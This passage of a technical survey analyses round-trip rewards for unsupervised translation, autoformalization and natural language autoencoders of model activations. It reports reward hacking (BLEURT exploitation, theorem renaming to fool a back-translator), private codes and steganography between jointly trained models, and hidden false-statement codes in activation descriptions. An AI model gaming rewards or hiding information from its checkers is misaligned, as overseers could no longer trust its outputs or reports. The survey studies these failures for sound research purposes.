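The clearest improvements are on sentences where the original model had lost the meaning of the source. One English source sentence contains the phrase "a country from which we are separated by only two nations". Before training, the 1.3B model translated it into a fluent Friulian sentence in which a minister calls for strengthening "our identity". No back-translator could recover the original from that, and the trained model's version is close to the reference. Smaller errors remained. In another Friulian example, the model translated "dog treats" as "houses" before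 training and as "bells for dogs" afterwards, which is closer to the English but still wrong.

The reward depends only on the English at either end, so the model could have written nonsense in between. To check for this, Attia and Fikri used Goldfish, a family of small language models that each cover one language, to measure how probable the translations were as ordinary text. The average log-probability rose for five of the six languages, most for Dyula, and fell slightly for Bhojpuri. This makes gibberish unlikely but is little evidence of accuracy, since the sentence about the minister was fluent too.

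If a judge for the target language exists, it can score the forward translation directly. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, did this with the same two NLLB models. Their reward averaged the scores of LaBSE, which compares the meanings of sentences in different languages, and COMET-Kiwi, which was trained on professional translators' ratings. Scores against references rose for all 13 languages tested, by up to 5.03 chrF++ points. But for Yoruba, the larger model gained only 0.12 points and did slightly worse on an independent measure. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Both judges were trained on parallel text, so nobody could build their equivalents for Klingon. A small study in the same paper found that people notice the improvement in translations when automatic scores rise a lot, but not when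 they rise a little, so readers of Bhojpuri might see no difference after Attia and Fikri's training.

### Choosing the comparer

Each common comparer has a characteristic weakness.

| Comparer | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Character overlap (chrF++) | Gives partial credit for related forms such as "tablet" and "tablets" | Penalizes synonyms |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | Is simple and rewards correct phrases | Gives weak translators little to learn from, because few of their phrases match |
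| Similarity of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning | Accepts a paraphrase | May hardly change when a number or a "not" does |
| Likelihood of the original | Requires no sampled back-translation and gives credit for near misses | Still depends on the original's exact wording |
| A model trained on human ratings (BLEURT) | Comes closest to human judgment on ordinary text | Offers the translator a complicated function to exploit |

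Overlap and likelihood score a translation differently when the back-translator splits its probability between two synonyms. Suppose the original word is "quick", and the back-translator gives "fast" a probability of 0.6 and "quick" 0.3. A sampled back-translation will probably contain "fast", which doesn't match the original. A likelihood comparer always counts the 0.3 assigned to "quick".

Attia and Fikri tested several ways of comparing the back-translation with the original in six combinations of language and model size. Rewarding chrF++ alone raised the forward translations' chrF++ by an average of 2.47 points, compared with 1.60 for BLEU alone and 2.41 for the two together. Testing with chrF++ may slightly favor the chrF++ reward, but the test compared forward translations with references, while the reward compared the original English with its back-translation.

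They also tried BLEURT on Central Aymara. The BLEURT scores of the back-translations rose while the forward translations collapsed, because the model had learned to produce English that BLEURT rated highly however bad the Aymara was. The model used the same weights to translate in both directions, so training could change the English outputs directly.

BLEURT does not always fail in this way. *TRANS-ZERO* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it successfully in a more elaborate loop. Each candidate translation passes through further languages before returning to the original one, and the model is trained to prefer candidates that preserve the meaning. A trick that exploits BLEURT's flaws would have to work along many different routes. After a brief warm start on translation instructions, this training raised the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.4 to 73.3 on BLEURT, scored against references,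 for translation between languages other than English. Supervised training on 5 million pairs gave the same score. The *TRANS-ZERO* model also improved on COMET-Kiwi, which was not used as the reward.

Zou and colleagues also tried to avoid punishing free translations. They compared the texts that returned from the longer routes with both the original and the candidate's own direct back-translation, and kept the higher score. In one example, the source contained the phrase "the chickens gonna come home to roost", and the system ranked a Chinese sentence about getting one's comeuppance above a literal one about chickens flying back to the nest. But the second comparison does not use the original. If a candidate has "ten tablets" where the original has two, and every later translation keeps the ten, that comparison does not detect the error.

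Word overlap can work well when the translator is already strong. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used BLEU to compare back-translations with the originals while training Seed-X-7B-Instruct, one of the best open translation models. Across 756 pairings of 28 languages, the model's scores against reference translations rose from 28.8 to 30.3 on BLEU and from 87.0 to 89.1 on COMET, a learned measure of quality. Human experts rated the trained model about as good as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two much larger models, and better than Google Translate.

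An example in the paper also shows that BLEU penalizes rewording even when the meaning barely changes. The source sentence describes how the West lost touch with its "Greek philosophical and scientific roots" as knowledge of the language declined. One Chinese translation came back almost word for word and scored 82. Another scored only 16, and She and colleagues present it as a case of semantic drift. But apart from the tense, its back-translation differs from the source only in wording. For example, it has "understanding of the Greek language" instead of "knowledge of Greek", and "fades" instead of "declined".

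### Training the back-translator or freezing it

A weak back-translator penalizes correct translations. In an example from She and colleagues, a correct German translation renders "quick" as "schnelle". If the back-translator returns "fast", the forward translator loses reward even though its translation was correct. Training the back-translator should make such errors rarer, and using one model for both directions also saves memory.

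However, training the forward translator and back-translator together can produce a private code, in which wording carries information between them although its ordinary meaning is false. For example, a pair that swaps "left" and "right" in both directions earns the same reward as a correct pair. A KL penalty discourages this when the starting model already uses the words correctly. A frozen back-translator cannot adapt to a new code, but its existing mistakes stay the same throughout training, which gives the forward translator time to learn to exploit them.

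Another way to help a weak back-translator is to make its task easier. The answer to a mathematics problem rarely reveals the question on its own, so She and colleagues hide one number in the problem and ask the model to recover it from the rest of the problem and a proposed answer. In one problem about a triangle, the model recovered the hidden number 69.1% of the time when given the correct answer, 468, and never when given either of two wrong answers.

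Scoring by translating back works only if the hidden number depends on the answer. She and colleagues kept a question only when exactly one of the sampled answers led back to the right number. Leaving out this filter lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points for one model and 5.4 for another. With the filter, a 4-billion-parameter model reached roughly 35% accuracy, about the same as when it was trained with the true answers.

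For translation, they still compared whole sentences. Hiding one part might suit goals well. For example, a builder could remove "every" from "every alarm must bring a guard" and ask the back-translator to restore it from the formula. The builder would have to make sure the back-translator could not guess the missing word from the rest of the English.

### Copying the source

The easiest way to get a sentence back unchanged is not to translate it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Translate by Translating*, found that language models trained on reconstruction alone did learn to copy the source. Their reward therefore has several parts:

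- COMET-Kiwi's score for the forward translation
- the BLEU score between the back-translation and the original
- minus the BLEU score between the forward translation and the original
- a penalty of 0.5 for mixing languages

An output that copies the whole source gets the maximum round-trip score and an equal penalty for overlapping with it. Outputs in the wrong format receive −3 instead.

With this reward and no parallel text, Qwen3-8B-Base's score on news translation between English and Chinese rose from 31.2 to 56.3, averaged over two measures that use reference translations. Supervised training reached 53.6, and reinforcement learning with references also reached 56.3. But Qwen3-8B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, and the ordinary release of Qwen3-8B, which had been, scored 55.0 without any of this training. The method may therefore have taught the model to carry out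 translation requests more than it taught it Chinese. COMET-Kiwi is also trained on human ratings of translations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the round trip would have improved translation by itself.

A penalty for overlap between source and translation suits English and Chinese, which share few words. It is less suitable for formal targets, because a faithful Lean statement may need the same numbers and symbols as its source.

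### A back-translator that fills in the answer

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, a Stanford course project by Arsen Shebzukhov, applied a round-trip reward to Lean. Shebzukhov trained two copies of Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on about 75,000 pairs of English problems and Lean statements. One copy learned to translate into Lean and the other to translate back. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then updated only the copy that translates into Lean. For each problem, that copy generated eight Lean statements, and the reward for each was the embedding similarity between the original English and the back-translation.

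The mean similarity rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on 700 new problems from FineLeanCorpus, the collection used in training, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench. These scores came from the same frozen back-translator and comparer as the reward. They show that the model earned more reward on problems it had not seen, but not that its Lean was better, because any output that misled the back-translator in training would mislead it again in the test.

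The sample outputs show that this happened. In these three cases the model changed little in its Lean statement except the names, which don't affect what the statement means.

| Problem | Theorem name before | Theorem name after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of binomial coefficients | Nat.choose_sum | sum_of_binomial_coefficients | 0.311 | 0.923 |
| Writing *k* as *a*² + *b*² − *c*² | prove | prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k | 0.718 | 1.000 |
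| An inequality with two fractions | qwen | positive_integers_a_b_c_d | 0.590 | 0.988 |

Before reinforcement learning, the back-translator had returned all three statements in Lean instead of translating them. The English words in the new names apparently led it to respond in English. In the second case it reproduced the original problem word for word, which explains the perfect score. Shebzukhov reports that the back-translator copied problems this way when the Lean resembled English, and that these copies earned full reward regardless of the Lean's quality.

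The third translation is wrong. The problem is to prove that 1 − *a*/*b* − *c*/*d* is greater than 1/1983³ for positive integers where *a*/*b* + *c*/*d* is less than 1. Both Lean versions treat every quantity as a natural number, and Lean discards the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so 1/1983³ becomes 0. The condition now holds only when *a*/*b* and *c*/*d* both round down to 0, so the theorem states only that 1 is greater than 0. The back-translator still produced the original inequality, since the symbols look the same and can be translated without working out what they mean in Lean.

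The score depended little on whether the output was Lean. After supervised training, a larger model with 9 billion parameters still wrote mathematical reasoning in English instead of Lean statements. Its mean score on FineLeanCorpus was 0.585, higher than the 0.513 of the smaller model, which did write Lean. For the problem with two fractions, its English notes scored 0.738. A compiler check like the one in FormaRL would have rejected these outputs, and Shebzukhov recommends adding one. It would not have rejected the renamed theorems or the rounded fractions, which are valid Lean.

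Shebzukhov considers the gain on PutnamBench more trustworthy than the one on FineLeanCorpus, where many problems follow similar patterns. But the problem with the fractions comes from PutnamBench, and nobody has measured how much of either gain came from better Lean code.

Attia and Fikri could answer the corresponding question because they had compared their translations with references. Shebzukhov's two datasets also contain a Lean version of every problem, but the study used these for only one measurement after reinforcement learning. It measured how improbable the given Lean statements in part of FineLeanCorpus were under the model. That figure rose from 0.680 to 0.691, so the model had become a little less likely to write the given translations. The new theorem names could explain the rise without any loss of accuracy, but the rise is not evidence of improvement either.

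## Which wrong translations pass a round trip

The round-trip reward compares two texts in the source language, so a wrong translation can earn full reward if the back-translator undoes the mistake. A short calculation shows how many mistakes can pass this way and what a builder can add to rule some out.

### What the reward measures

The calculation is simplest when the comparer is a likelihood, as in Xia and colleagues' dual learning. Let *X* be a goal drawn at random from the training set and *Y* its translation. The back-translator assigns *X* the probability *q*(*X* | *Y*), and the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

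Two quantities from information theory determine the maximum average reward. The entropy *H*(*X*) is the average uncertainty about the goal before anyone reads the translation. Four equally common goals have an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of them. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is how much the translation reduces that uncertainty for a reader who knows exactly how the translator behaves.

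Such a reader would give the original its true probability, *p*(*X* | *Y*), and would earn *I*(*X*;*Y*) − *H*(*X*) on average. Any other reader earns less, and the shortfall is the average KL divergence between *p* and *q*:

average of log *q*(*X* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Y*) − *H*(*X*) − average KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average reward is at most *I*(*X*;*Y*) − *H*(*X*). David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2003. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) describes it in terms of an encoder and a decoder, which here are the forward translator and the back-translator. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the same expression for the shortfall.

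Training cannot change *H*(*X*), which depends only on the goals in the training set. It can raise the reward by putting more information about the source into the translation, or by fitting the back-translator more closely to how the forward translator translates. The formula does not include the ordinary meaning of the target words.

This is why a pair of models can swap "left" and "right" in both directions without penalty. Any comparer that uses only the original and the back-translation will miss this swap and any other relabelling, meaning an exchange of target sentences that the back-translator reverses.

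### Four goals and 24 codes

Suppose a control system accepts four equally common goals: open the valve, close the valve, raise the heat and lower the heat. The target language has one phrase for each, plus a vaguer phrase for adjusting the valve. The table shows the average reward for each translator after the back-translator has fully adapted to it.

| Translator | Information that survives | Average reward |
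|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 bits | 0 |
| Swaps "open" and "close" | 2 bits | 0 |
| Uses a wrong phrase for every goal, but a different one each time | 2 bits | 0 |
| Writes "adjust the valve" for both valve goals | 1.5 bits | −0.5 |
| Writes the same phrase for everything | 0 bits | −2 |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the four goals with the four specific phrases. All 24 earn full reward, including the nine that get every goal wrong. The vague translator never produces the opposite of what the user wanted, yet it earns less reward than the one that translates a request to open valves as a request to close them.

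A builder could also require each phrase to appear in the translations as often as it does in real target text. How much this helps depends on the phrase frequencies.

| Frequencies of the four goals | Codes that pass both tests |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 24 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the two valve goals can be swapped, and so can the two heat goals. In the last row, every frequency is different, so only the correct code fits.

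But the last row assumes that people mention each goal as often in one language as in the other. Suppose the target text comes from a colder plant, where "raise the heat" has a frequency of 0.4, "lower the heat" 0.3, "open the valve" 0.2 and "close the valve" 0.1. One code still matches these frequencies exactly, but it translates "open the valve" as "raise the heat" and gets the other three goals wrong too.

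Image translation has the same problem. CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of picture into another without matched examples, combines a round trip with a test of whether the outputs look like real target images. The paper that introduced it, *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), points out that this test alone would accept any random permutation of the target images, and adds the round trip to narrow the choice of mappings. The round trip excludes mappings that lose information, but it excludes none of the 24 codes above, since all are reversible.

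*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves this in general. If one pair of translators meets both requirements perfectly, then rearranging the source items in any way that preserves their probabilities gives another perfect pair. Any two perfect pairs differ by exactly one such rearrangement. A wrong solution therefore exists whenever two items are equally common, or when the data vary continuously, as images do. The paper also shows that a CycleGAN trained to translate a domain into itself can learn a rearrangement, even though it could leave every item unchanged. CycleGAN's designers had suggested a further penalty for changing inputs already in the target form. This penalty helps little when the two forms are very different, because the builder then has to give it a small weight.

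Real texts provide evidence beyond the frequencies of single phrases, such as the order of the phrases. Suppose each day's log, in both languages, lists the four goals once, in the order open the valve, raise the heat, lower the heat, close the valve. All four goals are equally common, so their frequencies can't rule out any of the 24 codes, but only one code preserves the order. If the log runs continuously without marking where each day begins, four codes preserve it.

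### Freezing the back-translator

A frozen back-translator that can already translate the target language rules out the other 23 codes. If the forward translator translates "open the valve" as the phrase for "close the valve", the back-translator returns "close the valve", so the KL term stays large and the reward is low.

For each source *x*, the forward translator now gets the most reward by writing the *y* that maximizes *q*(*x* | *y*), the text from which this particular back-translator is most likely to produce the original. That text will often be a correct translation, but not always. Suppose the correct phrase for "open the valve" can also mean "open the tap", so the back-translator gives the original a probability of only 0.90. If it has also learned to translate the phrase for "remove the valve" as "open the valve" with probability 0.99, the wrong phrase gets the higher reward.

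A KL penalty limits the damage only if the wrong phrase was rare to begin with. With a penalty of weight β and rewards that are not normalized as they are in GRPO, the optimal translator writes each *y* with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × *q*(*x* | *y*)^(1/β)

With *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, the exponent is 25, so training multiplies the odds of the wrong phrase by (0.99/0.90)²⁵, or about 11. A wrong phrase that the starting model wrote once for every million correct ones will remain very rare, but one that it wrote once for every ten will end up about as common as the correct phrase.

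The back-translator may also recover the original without using the translation's meaning. For example, English theorem names led one back-translator to write out the original problem. The builder also needs some reason to think the back-translator was competent to begin with. Attia and Fikri had no frozen back-translator, since the same weights translated in both directions. NLLB's earlier training on parallel text, rather than the reward, probably kept their model's Aymara close to real Aymara.

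### Why translation without paired text works at all

The relabelling argument seems to rule out too much, because systems have learned to translate between human languages without any matched pairs of sentences. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, began by building a dictionary from unmatched text. For each language, a program assigns every word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. A second program looks for a rotation that lines up the French vectors with the English ones, and pairs each French word with the nearest English word. Few rotations fit well, because words in real languages are not spread evenly in all directions. This dictionary was 84.5% accurate from French to English.

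The system first translated word by word. It then repeatedly translated real sentences and trained on recovering the originals from the translations. In each step, one direction stayed frozen while the other learned, so neither was rewarded for producing translations that the other could reverse more easily. This removes much of the training pressure toward a code, though words swapped in the initial dictionary could stay swapped.

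On English-to-French image captions, the score rose from 8.54 BLEU for word-by-word translation to 27.48 after one round and 32.76 after three. Training on matched pairs gave 56.83. The system got dictionary information from both the word vectors and the first batch of translations. Removing either source lowered the first-round score by only about two points, but removing both lowered it to 8.78, so the round trip did little without rough information about which words correspond.

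Lample and colleagues also used round-trip BLEU to choose between models. The score's correlation with real translation quality averaged 0.95 when they used it to decide when to stop training and 0.75 when they used it to compare settings. They didn't use the score as a reward in this experiment, so these correlations don't show how far it can be trusted under reinforcement learning.

A year later, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, called the task "ill-posed" because there are many ways to match the sentences of two languages. They credited success to a good starting point, a language model for each language, and repeated back-translation. The language models give higher scores to text that reads like real text, much like the frequency test in the valve example. They reached 28.1 BLEU from English to French and 25.2 from German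 to English. A neural version scored 25.1 from English to French when it started from word fragments that the two languages share, but 10.5 when it started from random values.

The method does worse when the languages are less similar. The best scores in the same study were 13.8 BLEU into Russian and 16.6 out of it. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) tested ten translation tasks in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* and found that performance suffered badly when the languages were dissimilar or the two collections of text covered different subjects. In every experiment, systems with 50,000 matched pairs beat the best unsupervised result. The subject mismatch is a larger version of the colder plant problem.

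### What the theory requires

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that matched pairs are unnecessary under certain conditions. Their result about facts such as "sharks eat salmon" requires a language whose sentences are built from reusable parts, but a second result assumes nothing about grammar. It relies on some texts being nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", which is implausible in any language. In their model, a fraction α of all possible texts, chosen at random, is nonsense.

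A correct translator never turns real source text into nonsense, but a wrong one eventually will. If α is 0.1, a translator that gets 200 texts wrong has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of avoiding nonsense every time. One that gets only five wrong has a 59% chance. The error rate of the most plausible candidate is at most of the order of

log |Θ| / (α · min(*m*, |*T*|))

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, *m* the number of source texts observed and |*T*| the number of texts in the source language. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct cases in which no method can beat this by more than a constant factor. Learning from matched pairs gives a similar bound, without α or the limit set by |*T*|, so in this model the lack of pairs costs surprisingly little.

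The assumptions are strong:

- Every candidate is one-to-one, and the correct translator is among them.
- The plausibility model never gives a correct translation a probability of zero.
- A description of the translator takes far fewer bits than a description of the language.
- Computing time is unlimited.

The assumption of random nonsense may be the least realistic one for goals. Swapping "left" and "right" turns most sensible instructions into other sensible instructions, so this error would produce nonsense far less often than we would expect from α.

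Still, consistent mistakes can become conspicuous as the text grows. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 assigns a probability of about 10⁻²² to an accurate account of a whale returning from a reef where there were many sea turtles. A mistranslation that consistently places the turtles in an ocean basin gets about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because GPT-3's training text reflects that turtles don't live there. A translator could change the turtles as well, but it would then have to change whatever else the whales say about turtles. Paradise and colleagues have since argued that, for sufficiently complex languages, the English output may be enough to evaluate a translator without interacting with the animals or observing their surroundings.

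Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong translator could still go undetected. They imagine two beings who converse through such a translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Photographs hidden in maps

In the valve example, a correct translation preserves everything, but many correct translations should leave some information out. A street map omits the color of the roofs, so nobody could reconstruct an aerial photograph from a correct map. In the formula, *I*(*X*;*Y*) is then smaller than *H*(*X*) for any correct translator, and a translator can earn full reward only by putting information into the map that doesn't belong there.

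Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN hides information about the original image in its translation. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, with no photograph matched to its map. The network turned a new photograph into a realistic map and then into an almost perfect copy of the photograph. The copy included a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the same area of the map looked solid gray.

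The network had encoded the details in faint, fine-grained variations in the map's colors. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues could also make the network produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to almost any map. The signal required for this became weaker during training, so the back-translator was learning to respond to fainter cues.

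A translator can also hide information in text. Suppose a formal language has no way to express "please". The translator could write "*A* and *B*" for polite requests and "*B* and *A*" for the rest, and the back-translator could then restore the politeness. This code is harmless because the two formulas mean the same thing. Other codes may make the translation wrong, if the translator adds a false condition or picks a less accurate word to carry the missing detail.

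Chu and colleagues suggest storing the extra information separately, such as in a fourth image channel beside red, green and blue. For goals, the translator could write a separate note that the back-translator reads but the system carrying out the goal does not. But the translator might then put part of the goal in the note instead of the formula, and the reward would not reveal the omission.

### English that stops being English

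Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how far a language can change when two models use it to pass information. One agent translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. Both started with supervised training on transcripts of talks, then trained together on image captions. The first agent's reward was based on the probability the second gave to the correct German caption. The training did not use the correct English captions, so they could serve as an independent test of the first agent's English.

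The table gives BLEU scores. The fluency reward comes from a language model trained on English text, and the image reward comes from a model that scores how well the English message fits the picture.

| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
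| Both learn, with a fluency reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both learn, with fluency and image rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

When both agents learned without further constraints, the German improved by 8.2 points while the English lost more than half its score. Training the second agent alone improved the German by 6.1 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on making the English worse. Adding the fluency reward improved both languages, so the drifted English was not the best code for the task.

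Some of the drift was repetition and lost grammar, but the agents also gave a word a new meaning. One version of the first agent described a child on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second agent correctly wrote in German that a child was sitting on a rock. Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with "child". This version of the first agent used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions in which the correct English contained "child".

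The fluency reward made such relabelling less common but did not eliminate it, since a sentence about a punk can still be fluent English. Lee and colleagues saw no examples once they added the image reward. The image model provides an independent check because it learned what English words refer to separately from the agents. Most goals come without a picture, so a builder would need another independent check.

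*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) found a similar trade-off in the same game with a different training method. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2. Its remedy, having new students repeatedly imitate the agents for a short time, kept the English much closer to normal while the German still improved. The imitation must be short, because the English score dropped when the students imitated for too long. The same risk of a private code arises with natural language autoencoders, which also train a writer and a reader together.

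### A consistency test for truth

The same ambiguity appears when the source is a language model's internal state and the target is a simple "true" or "false". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without giving it any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations and gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimizes

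(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the loss is 0.01.

Across ten datasets and the five models included in the average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When one model was shown a series of wrongly answered questions to encourage false answers, its direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS was 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

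The loss is the same if the probe swaps "true" and "false" everywhere. Burns and colleagues knew this and reported whichever of the two labellings was more accurate. They also suggested using conjunctions to tell the two labellings apart without labelled data. "A and B" can't be true more often than A, so if a probe labels "A and B" true more often than A, its labels are reversed.

But the swap can vary from question to question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers with zero loss. A simple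 probe can express only some of them, and the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to learn the true set.

To see what such methods find, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to movie reviews and asked whether each review was positive. In one test with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they ended half the reviews with "Banana" and half with "Shed". Accuracy on the real question fell to 50%, the level of chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the final word with 100% accuracy, and simpler methods often did too.

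In a more realistic test, each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert at classifying movie reviews and stated whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. They could have been detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than a representation of her beliefs. Another experiment avoided that explanation by never stating her answer. In the examples given to the model, Alice dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers, while still classifying other texts well. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

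These results resemble the problem of the human simulator. Any coherent person's beliefs satisfy the same consistency rules as the truth, and representing many people's beliefs helps a language model predict what they write. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that adding more rules of logic would exclude distractions like "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated person.

Later methods have tried to narrow the choice in other ways. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately, to remove prominent features before probing for truth. The most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has the model label a set of questions and fix any contradictions. The model then trains on most of the labels, relabels the rest, and repeats this until the labels predict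 one another well. This excludes most of the 1,024 arbitrary answer sets, because random labels don't predict one another, but Alice's opinions might well pass.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods succeed because the pretrained model acts as a prior that favors some consistent sets of answers over others. It describes the whole process as semi-supervised, since the model has already learned from human text. The dictionary inferred from word vectors plays a similar role in unsupervised translation. The prior can still favor the wrong answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes among its challenges features that are more prominent to the model than truth and that people can't detect.

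## Translating a model's internal states into English: what round-trip training produced

A language model represents its internal state at each word of a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations have no reference translations, because nobody fully knows what any of them means. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a round-trip reward to translate activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

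Here the activation is the source and English is the target, whereas a person's goal usually starts out in English. This reversal makes it easier to study what the reward produces, because people can read the target. They can check what a description implies about the text the model was processing, though not what it implies about the model's thinking. Other researchers have since repeated the training on open models and counted how many of the statements about the text are true.

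### Training the pair

The forward translator, called the activation verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder token (a word or part of a word) standing in for the vector. The program replaces the placeholder's numbers with the activation, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The back-translator, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy of the same model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It estimates the original activation from the description alone.

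Unmodified copies of the model can't do this. They were never trained on a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

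Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its descriptions were educated guesses. One text, about a 1519 purge at the Korean court, broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude described it as a formal historical chronicle that was about to recount a cabinet meeting, and noted that the unfinished name had to be completed first.

Reinforcement learning came next. For each activation *h*, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor turns each one into a guess *ĥ*. The reward is

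*r* = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the squared distance between the two, with a minus sign so that a closer match earns more. Both are scaled to length 1 first. In the open-model versions, GRPO then makes the better descriptions more likely. In the same step, the reconstructor trains on these descriptions to predict the original activations more closely. A KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned in the warm start.

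Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the round trip as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstructions) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 processors.

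### What keeps the descriptions in English

The reward does not require a description to be readable or true. As with any round trip, the two models could swap the meanings of words without losing reward. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the FVE rose. The warm start and the KL penalty therefore keep the text in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a hidden code.

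To look for such a code, they rewrote the finished descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French caused only small drops, and these didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences caused large drops, but these changes also discard information.

This is good evidence that the reconstructor was not relying on spelling, word order or unusual phrasing. It is much weaker evidence that the descriptions were true, because a code made of false statements, such as one that consistently named the wrong king, would still work after translation into French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes made of false statements in small synthetic models.

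The verbalizer can also take a shortcut by copying. An activation depends on the text that came before it, so quoting that text can help the reconstructor. Descriptions were limited to under 500 tokens, which kept them from copying longer texts in full, but they sometimes quoted whole sentences. To measure how much a short quotation helps, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only the last 12 tokens of each text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer can therefore reach an FVE in Anthropic's range without any insight into what the model is doing.

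Their ordinary verbalizer did not rely much on this. Its longest quotations averaged 2.8 tokens, but the average rose to 11.2 when they gave it activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one.

### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether someone could use the descriptions to predict facts that the activations probably contained. For three Claude models, performance on all five tests improved as the FVE rose. Some gains were small. On the test that required the description to support the right classification of a text, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A model with access to the original text would probably score highly on all five tests, so the results show that information survives the translation, but not that an NLA is necessary to get it.

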